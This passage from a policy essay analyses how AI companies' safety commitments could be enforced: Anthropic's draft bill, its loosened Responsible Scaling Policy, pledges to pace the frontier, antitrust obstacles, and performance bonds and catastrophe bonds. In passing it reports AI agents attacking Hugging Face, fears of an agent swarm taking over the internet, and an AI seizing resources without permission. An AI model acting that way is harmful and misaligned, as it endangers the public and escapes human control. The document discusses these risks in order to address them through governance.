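Under the draft, the government can block a dangerous model only if three steps succeed. An evaluator has to spot the danger and report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce then has to decide to act and build a detailed case of its own. Finally, the case has to succeed in court, and Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the evaluator or Commerce. If the chances of success at the three steps were 80%, 70% and 60%, the government would block about one dangerous model in three.

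Because the risk must be imminent, the decision also comes as late as possible. By then the company has paid for the training run and may already be using the model internally. Commerce would have to persuade a judge quickly, against a company that knows the model far better than the government does.

Under the balancing test, the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. This harm is greatest for the most useful and profitable models, so the higher G is, the harder the model would be to block. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm to the public of not blocking the model. He also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

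The evaluators would be a weak first step in this chain. They could certify themselves, the companies could pay them, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would license evaluators. But Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than that bill on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

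*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language, but left out some of what the company would ultimately like. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using that power must not be so high that nobody uses it when it matters. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the parts that override state law.

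The worry about abuse is reasonable. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted, and a judge with life tenure has less reason than a president to care who wins a race. But Cimino's comparison with workplace safety supports the opposite conclusion because, as Mowshowitz observes, the labor secretary can get a temporary order against an imminently dangerous workplace without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case, under a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge.

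Amodei had earlier described something closer to this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him saying in June that the release of models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Under that rule, a company must show that its model is safe enough, and any delay keeps the model off the market. The October draft instead requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, so delay favors release.

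### Amodei's principles of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation that would bring enforcement forward again. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, so the first assessment would be due before they had a finished model to lose. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organizations would test the models, and evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a "well-defined administrative process".

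The other two principles concern speed. One would require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The other would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

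Amodei's position on state law also differed from the October draft's. He wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, strongly agreed with both points.

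An American law would equalize burdens only among the companies it covers. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centers. If those controls failed, the government would have the same reason to relax the speed limits that a company has to relax its own policy.

The principles are an outline, not yet a bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely.

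## The view that a promise should bind only while rivals are bound

A law that delays every comparable model removes most of the disadvantage of waiting. Some people in the industry think rival companies could get much of the same effect by promising to hold back for as long as the others do. Such a promise is a competitor-contingent commitment. Rivals can enforce it without going to court, because if one company races ahead, the others can race too. Anthropic is the clearest holder of this view, which it adopted in place of a stricter promise.

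### How Anthropic dropped its duty to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what other companies did.

The next three versions kept the duty but loosened some of the rules around it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the revisions. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further testing rather than automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed them. In May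 2025 it decided that its current security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are persuasive. Testing every three months, for instance, had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the duty. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI be able to argue strongly that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects,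 keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, and publish reports on the risks, all of which a company could do without being able to make that argument.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

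The argument works best for a company in the middle of the pack, because its pause would not affect the frontier. It is weaker for a leader. Amodei conceded in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a leader that stopped would presumably slow the field at least a little. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's in-house institute argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. That is probably right, but the new front-runner might be several months behind the old one, and those months could be useful.

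### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had presented the duty to pause as a commitment that held regardless of what its rivals did, so critics can accuse it of breaking a promise. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and they look to have been right. The reason Anthropic gave is older than the company. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper, by Amanda Askell (who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic) and others, that described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem.

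The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing it would have required the company to write a detailed case about the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals and to explain how it had reduced that risk. It would not in itself have required a pause, so the announcement is poor evidence that Anthropic was escaping an imminent halt and better evidence that the policy's thresholds were no longer remote.

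Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. It made the change openly, before it had ever been required to pause alone, and for a reason that concerns public safety as well as its own business. It had also said in 2024 that it aimed to offer an example that other companies might draw on. Other companies did publish frameworks, but OpenAI and Google left themselves room to respond to careless rivals, so a company that kept an unconditional duty to pause could have found itself alone. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

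Anthropic probably did not break its word in the narrow sense, because it amended the promise before having to keep it. But this is the weakness that Kydland and Prescott described. Anyone who joined the company in 2023 because of the duty to pause had already given it their work by the time it amended the promise. Freedom to pause is a poor substitute for that duty, since every company has it. And if calling the policy a "living document" is enough to justify this change, it would also be enough to justify dropping any other commitment, including the ones about competitors.

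### What Anthropic now owes if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains three commitments, each tied to a scenario. Their terms did not change between February and July 2026, when Version 3.4 took effect.

| Scenario | Which rivals count | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
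|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | All of them: none will soon have such a model | Clear | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | All that have a highly capable model or soon will | Strong | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
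| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Any one, if Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar or lower cost | Strong | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both duties to delay depend on the term "highly capable". Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better methods combined, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

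The July revision settled a doubtful case in the company's favor. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is constant or slowing because other sources of growth are declining. It reasons that the existing trend may then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic itself decides whether that acceleration amounts to a doubling.

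Anthropic also decides whether it is in the lead and how careful its rivals are. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on each risk report, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy. One useful check is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already pose.

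Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then use its best judgment. Because a duty to delay requires clear or strong evidence, Anthropic normally owes no delay when it is in doubt. Doubt is more likely because the evidence must cover all rivals. If Anthropic were 80% sure of each of four rivals, and its judgments were independent, it would be only 41% sure of all four. A rival's secrecy can release Anthropic from either duty by preventing it from showing that the rival is far behind or has strong safeguards.

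Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, but the third has done little. Anthropic's commitments do not require it to delay, because it is not in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. This exemption is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone in a close race with a careless rival would do harm. In the July text, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the commitments do not cover. But a firm promise would also be most valuable to people outside the company during a close race.

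### The offers to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to use them. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

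Some opponents took the statement as a call for a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference. Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

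1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally and immediately. The limits on progress depend on other companies, and the global agreement depends on other governments. Amodei called the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They could supply good evidence of what rivals are doing, which Appendix A mostly lacks.

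His two reasons for acting now were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make them safe.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. That offer was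 concrete, but Altman endorsed slowing down alongside others without defining how much OpenAI would slow or which companies would have to join it. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

### A margin that shrinks

Even a perfect agreement among American companies could slow them only so much. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

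If the lead were eight months, American companies could slow by eight months at most, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If Chinese developers then closed the gap to three months, American companies could slow by only three, even though the models would be more dangerous by then. Slowing down also uses up the lead. Appendix A works the same way on a smaller scale, since Anthropic's duty to delay while it is ahead ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

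When AI speeds up its own development, a month's lead means a larger gap in capability than it used to, which makes the lead harder to give up. So G, the gain from refusing to slow, can rise as the time available runs out.

Amodei's remedy is to protect the lead through export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country may have the best model while another has AI working in more factories and vehicles, and the best model in September may not be the best in October. Without an agreed measure, nobody can calculate how far it is safe to slow down, and a company that would rather not slow down can choose the measure on which China looks closest. Bauschard also cites a warning that China's leaders might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if they thought American companies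 were nearing general AI. A wider lead would give American companies more time, but it might also make the race more dangerous.

Few governments were receptive in September. Within days of the essay, Trump dismissed the campaign as a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments ruled out halting AI (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei noted in November that the White House had since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can help build trust but does not slow AI development.

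### Who goes first

If every company promises to slow down only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without slowing down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company could be confident that the others would pause, and Felstead recalls that none did.

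Some critics think the companies are using one another as an excuse not to slow down. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) objects that they could simply act alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. Rivals have a further reason to be wary because, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and it would stay in front if all the companies slowed equally.

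Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. It waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei would accept if the law bound everyone. That gap is about what the reciprocity view predicts. The 14-day wait is also a partial answer to Sacks, because it shows that a company will do something alone.

Amodei argues that going first can also benefit a company. In what he calls the Race to the Top, a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies soon become more interested in it. In the formula, this raises V, the value of being trusted. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's "top" is far from good enough, and that Anthropic pushes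 others to race by racing to stay in front. The mechanism probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice relative to the talent they attract. A long halt to training would require far more sacrifice, and researchers who want to work on the newest models might leave.

A company that judges whether its rivals are still bound can use that judgment to excuse itself from its own promise. Karnofsky described pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, and a company in a close race would feel similar pressure to find that a rival was careless. It could do so without lying, because rivals reveal little about their safeguards and a busy executive can easily read their silence as neglect.

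Retaliation works only if the other companies notice the breach in time. If progress were running at twice its normal rate, a company that secretly resumed development for three months would gain six months' worth of ordinary progress. If that put it far enough ahead, its rivals could not erase the lead by resuming too.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A threshold pledge avoids the problem of going first because signatories owe nothing until a stated number have signed. Crowdfunding and many treaties work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States refused to ratify it, but the protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia had joined.

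Suppose there are five equal AI companies. A month's slowdown costs each company that joins 10, plus 7.5 for each rival that doesn't slow down, because customers switch to that rival. A company that slows down alone therefore loses 40. Suppose also that each company values a slower frontier at 20 if at least four companies slow down.

| Companies that slow | Cost to each | Benefit to each | Net |
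|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 20 | +2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | +10 |

A pledge that takes effect only once four companies have signed is safe to sign, because no company will have to slow down alone or with too few others. It can also take effect if one company refuses to sign, whereas Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful.

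If the promise takes effect once four of the five companies sign, each would like to be the one that stays out. That company benefits from slower progress at the frontier without slowing down itself, and it takes some of the others' customers. Requiring all five to sign solves this, because there is then no slowdown if any company stays out. But it also gives each company a veto, including one that cares little about safety. The Kyoto Protocol had a milder version of this problem, because with the United States outside, it could not take effect without Russia, which put Russia in a strong bargaining position.

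Which companies sign matters as much as how many. Four cautious companies could meet the threshold while the most reckless one carried on, so a better pledge might require signatories that together hold a given share of the world's AI computing power. A threshold is also more useful for starting an agreement than for sustaining it. If exactly four companies had joined, any one of them could release the other three by leaving, and a dangerous new capability would give all four a stronger reason to leave.

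Anthropic's institute came fairly close to a threshold pledge when it wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause "if other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. To turn this into a pledge, someone would have to decide how many developers must slow down, which ones, and what counts as slowing. The institute accepts that a credible pause also needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

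### Why antitrust law may forbid it

Even if companies settled all of this, their contract might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead points out that an agreement to pause has the form of a deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

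The legal risk rises as the companies bind themselves more firmly. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because the companies have no agreement. A formal contract carries much more risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would keep companies to a pause, such as firm duties, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. A threshold pledge with named signatories would presumably carry the same risk as a formal contract.

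Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider possible years of litigation, with triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. That risk could deter companies from making an agreement that a court would have upheld.

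Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. Governments would need only to permit the talks, not take part in them. The waiver would help companies begin, but it would not permit them to withhold products together, and it would not protect them in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and that, since then, the only standards agreed between competitors to receive even soft protection there have been those on sustainability.

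*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead. The suspicion has some basis, because companies that agree to release fewer models can also charge more for the ones they have. Felstead is more sympathetic to a pause but also opposes a general exemption. He would prefer the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when courts should weigh a safety pause on its merits. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors and have received several submissions in favor of protecting joint safety work. New guidance might reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

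Felstead thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He also thought this was the least likely reform in the near term.

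## The view that the promise should be paid for in advance

A company can make its promise costly to break without waiting for Congress or its rivals. While the promise is still easy to make, the company can hand over a valuable asset that it gets back if it keeps its word and loses if it doesn't. In escrow, a neutral party holds the asset and may release it only on stated conditions. A performance bond is a sum that the company forfeits if it breaks its promise. A company that posts a bond on its own also faces little antitrust risk.

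In the roofer's case, the penalty fell from 20 to 10 after the great storm because the firm had spent its money on other repairs. If the firm had deposited 20 with a bank when it signed the guarantee, that money would have remained available as a penalty after the storm. The firm would still have wanted to skip the repair, but it would already have put the 20 at risk. It would have agreed to do that only while it expected to keep its word.

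### What a company can hand over

| Asset | Who holds it | What makes the company lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | A bank or other neutral agent | An auditor's certificate of breach, or no proof of compliance by a set date |
| Performance bond | A surety company, which guarantees the sum for a fee | A claim that the surety accepts or a court upholds |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which promises to pay from its own funds | Someone presents the documents named in the letter |
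| Shares in trust | A trustee | A finding of breach, after which the trustee transfers the shares |
| Source code or model weights | An escrow agent with secure storage | A breach or the company's collapse, after which the agent hands over a copy |
| Computing capacity | A data-center operator, on a trustee's orders | A finding of breach, after which the operator cuts off the chips |

Cash held in escrow is the simplest form of advance payment, but an escrow agent only follows its instructions. A company that disputes the auditor's certificate can often freeze the money until a court decides. To make delay hurt the company instead, the instructions can require the agent to pay the beneficiary unless the company proves by a certain date that it has complied. The choice of beneficiary also matters, because a company would hardly mind losing its deposit to a charity it already supports, and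 an auditor who stood to receive the deposit would have a reason to find a breach. If the company and the beneficiary are the only parties, they can agree to cancel the arrangement, much as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI trigger.

A performance bond from a surety ties up less of the company's money, because the company pays the surety only a fee. If the surety has to pay out, it normally has the right to recover the money from the company. A solvent company therefore bears the loss, but a bankrupt one may not. The beneficiary gets paid either way, but the bond deters the company less as it approaches bankruptcy, unless the surety has demanded collateral.

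A bank pays out quickly on a letter of credit because it checks only the documents and does not investigate whether the company broke its promise. But banks often issue these letters for a year at a time, and a bank that sees trouble coming may decline to renew. A careful beneficiary insists on the right to draw the whole sum if the bank does not renew.

Shares rise and fall in value with the company, which helps if the promise comes due because of commercial success and hurts if it comes due because of an accident. Someone also has to decide how the trustee votes the shares until then. A large block could give the trustee more influence over the company than anyone intended.

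Software customers have long used escrow for source code, so that they can maintain a program if its supplier disappears. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are harder to use as a penalty. The company keeps its own copy, so it would lose only exclusivity. If the trigger is a model's ability to help make weapons, publishing the weights would cause the harm that the promise was meant to prevent, and giving them to a government laboratory would do the company little harm. Weights also lose value quickly as better models appear. Escrow makes more sense as a way to keep a dangerous model secure if its developer collapses.

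Computing capacity cannot be copied, so a company that loses its chips is worse off. The loss also lowers the gain from breaking the promise, because a company that has resumed training in secret needs those chips to benefit from it. But the company may be able to rent others elsewhere. The data-center operator might also be reluctant to cut off its largest customer, particularly if it has invested in that customer.

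### How large the bond has to be

After the great storm, the roofing firm gains 40 by breaking its guarantee. The court and the firm's reputation together deter it by only 6, so a bond has to supply the other 34. If B is the size of the bond and q is the chance that the firm forfeits it after a breach, the condition is

qB ≥ 34

Suppose locking up money costs the firm 5% a year, the difference between what the money would earn in the business and what it earns in escrow.

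| Chance of forfeiture after a breach (q) | Bond needed (B) | Yearly cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 57 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 1.9 |

At a q of 0.4, the bond has to be more than twice the gain it is meant to cancel, because a firm that cheats has a 60% chance of keeping its deposit. Better verification that raises q to 0.9 lowers the required bond, which frees 47 for other uses and saves about 2.4 a year. A firm would therefore benefit from extra inspections that achieve this for less than 2.4 a year.

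The inspectors may also find a breach where there was none. If an honest firm wrongly forfeits its bond with probability f, keeping the promise costs it fB on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)B ≥ 34. With q at 0.4 and f at 0.1, the minimum bond rises from 85 to 113. An honest firm can then expect to lose about 11 each time its promise comes due, so few firms would sign. With q at 0.9 and f still at 0.1, the minimum bond is about 43 and the expected loss about 4.

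The figure of 34 comes from the week after the storm. Based on figures from an ordinary week, the firm would seem to need no bond. Whoever sets the bond has to estimate how much the company would gain by breaking its promise when it comes due. The company knows the most about this, but it has an incentive to give a low estimate.

### When the prize is too large for a bond

Suppose a company could gain a lead worth $1 trillion by breaking a promise to pause. If nothing else deterred it, the bond would have to be $1.1 trillion if q is 0.9 and $2.5 trillion if q is 0.4. No company could set aside that much cash, and no bank or surety could prudently guarantee it.

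A bond is much more practical for smaller duties, such as giving evaluators access, reporting an incident on time or waiting two weeks before using a new model internally. If a two-week delay were worth $500 million to a company, a bond of about $560 million would be enough at a q of 0.9. That is a large sum, but a leading developer could raise it. Dividing a long pause into short periods might also help if somebody could notice a breach quickly and stop it, because the company would then gain only a few weeks' lead by cheating instead of the whole prize.

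Shares can rise in value along with the gain from breaking the promise, but cash can't. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would double in value if it broke its promise, and it has placed new shares in a trust. If it keeps the promise, the trustee cancels the shares. If it breaks the promise, the trustee gives them to a public fund, which then owns a fraction s of the company. The original shareholders have $1 trillion if the company keeps the promise and, on average, (1 − qs) × $2 trillion if it doesn't, where q is the probability that the fund receives the shares after a breach. To deter them, qs must be at least one half, so if q is 0.9, the trust needs shares worth about 56% of the company. If a breach would raise the company's value by only 10%, the trust needs about 10%. These percentages are the same whether the company is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion, so nobody has to add shares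 to the trust as the company grows.

It is hard to imagine investors putting more than half of a company at stake, though 10% seems possible. The method suits the windfall clause, which is triggered by enormous profits. A company could issue the shares to a trust at the start, when they are worth little, instead of promising a very large payment later. But dilution deters only people who care about the share price, and an executive who mainly wants to build the most powerful AI first may prefer half of a company that wins to all of one that comes second.

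### When the company cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties who cannot pay all that they are legally liable for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since most of those losses would fall on other people.

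In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and ℓ is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)ℓ is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company whose assets y are smaller than ℓ will instead minimize x + p(x)y, so it takes less care.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion in harm and its probability is 1/(10 + x), where x is the company's spending on care in millions of dollars. The best level of care costs $90 million and leaves a 1% chance of an accident. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, which here means it spent less than $90 million.

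| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 10% | $0 | 10% |
| $900 million | $20 million | 3.3% | $20 million | 3.3% |
| $3.6 billion | $50 million | 1.7% | $90 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $90 million | 1% | $90 million | 1% |

The negligence rule does better in the third row because a company that spends the full $90 million escapes liability. With these figures, a company needs only $2.5 billion, a quarter of the possible harm, for proper care to be its cheapest choice. This advantage depends on courts being able to define proper care, which is very hard to do in the case of a frontier AI model.

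Liability insurance could cover harm that a company can't pay for itself, but such companies have less reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear anyway. A government could make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and price policies accordingly. If insurers can't, compulsory insurance may make matters worse. Shavell imagined a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy. The utility might skimp on training its operators because the insurer would pay for an accident, whereas without the policy it would at least risk its own $200 million.

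Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both kinds of requirement may keep out some parties with few assets who ought to be allowed in. The earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but are so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator who could easily pay $100,000. In AI, the largest developers might well lobby for such a rule, since it would protect them from smaller competitors.

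### The few proposals for AI

Few published proposals would require an AI company to put up an asset that it would lose if it broke a safety promise. Most of the closest work is about paying for the damage from a disaster.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute doubts that the most powerful companies will take reasonable care, and under strict liability victims would not have to prove negligence. But the institute also expects harm too large for any insurer to cover. Harm that large could also exceed the developer's own assets, and by Shavell's result the developer would then ignore any liability beyond what it could pay.

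To address this problem, an article in Lawfare proposes that frontier AI companies share liability for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay. The proposal is based on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. In Shavell's terms, y would become the industry's combined assets. But a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably reduce the value of all the others on the same day, so the industry's guarantee would carry the same wrong-way risk as AIG's.

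AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors lose the amount released. The money is available even if the developer is bankrupt, so in this respect the design is better than a promise to compensate victims.

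The amounts of cover are small, however. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount for uncertainty, so the yearly payment is 10% to 14% of the money raised. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to the article, but even $5 billion is only half the harm in the example above.

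A payout does not punish the developer, because investors lose the money. The incentive comes earlier, from a surcharge on the developer's yearly payment that would rise and fall with an independent index of its safety practices. The developer would then pay for carelessness before the trigger, but at $10 million a year, which Anthropic takes in within a few hours, the charge would be easy to ignore. The article suggests that regulators could make larger coverage a condition of a license.

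The article is more useful on how to release the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, is quick to establish but may not correspond to real harm. The article suggests combining them, so that the event moves the money into escrow and the court's decision releases it. A bond against a broken promise could work the same way. An auditor's finding would immediately cut off the company's access to the deposit, and a court could take longer to decide who receives it.

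### What a bankruptcy court can reach

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the U.S. Code's *Automatic stay* section bars anyone from starting or continuing a lawsuit over the company's earlier conduct, or enforcing an earlier judgment against its property. The stay is meant to prevent creditors from racing to seize the company's assets, but it also prevents someone to whom the company made a safety promise from enforcing it in the ordinary way.

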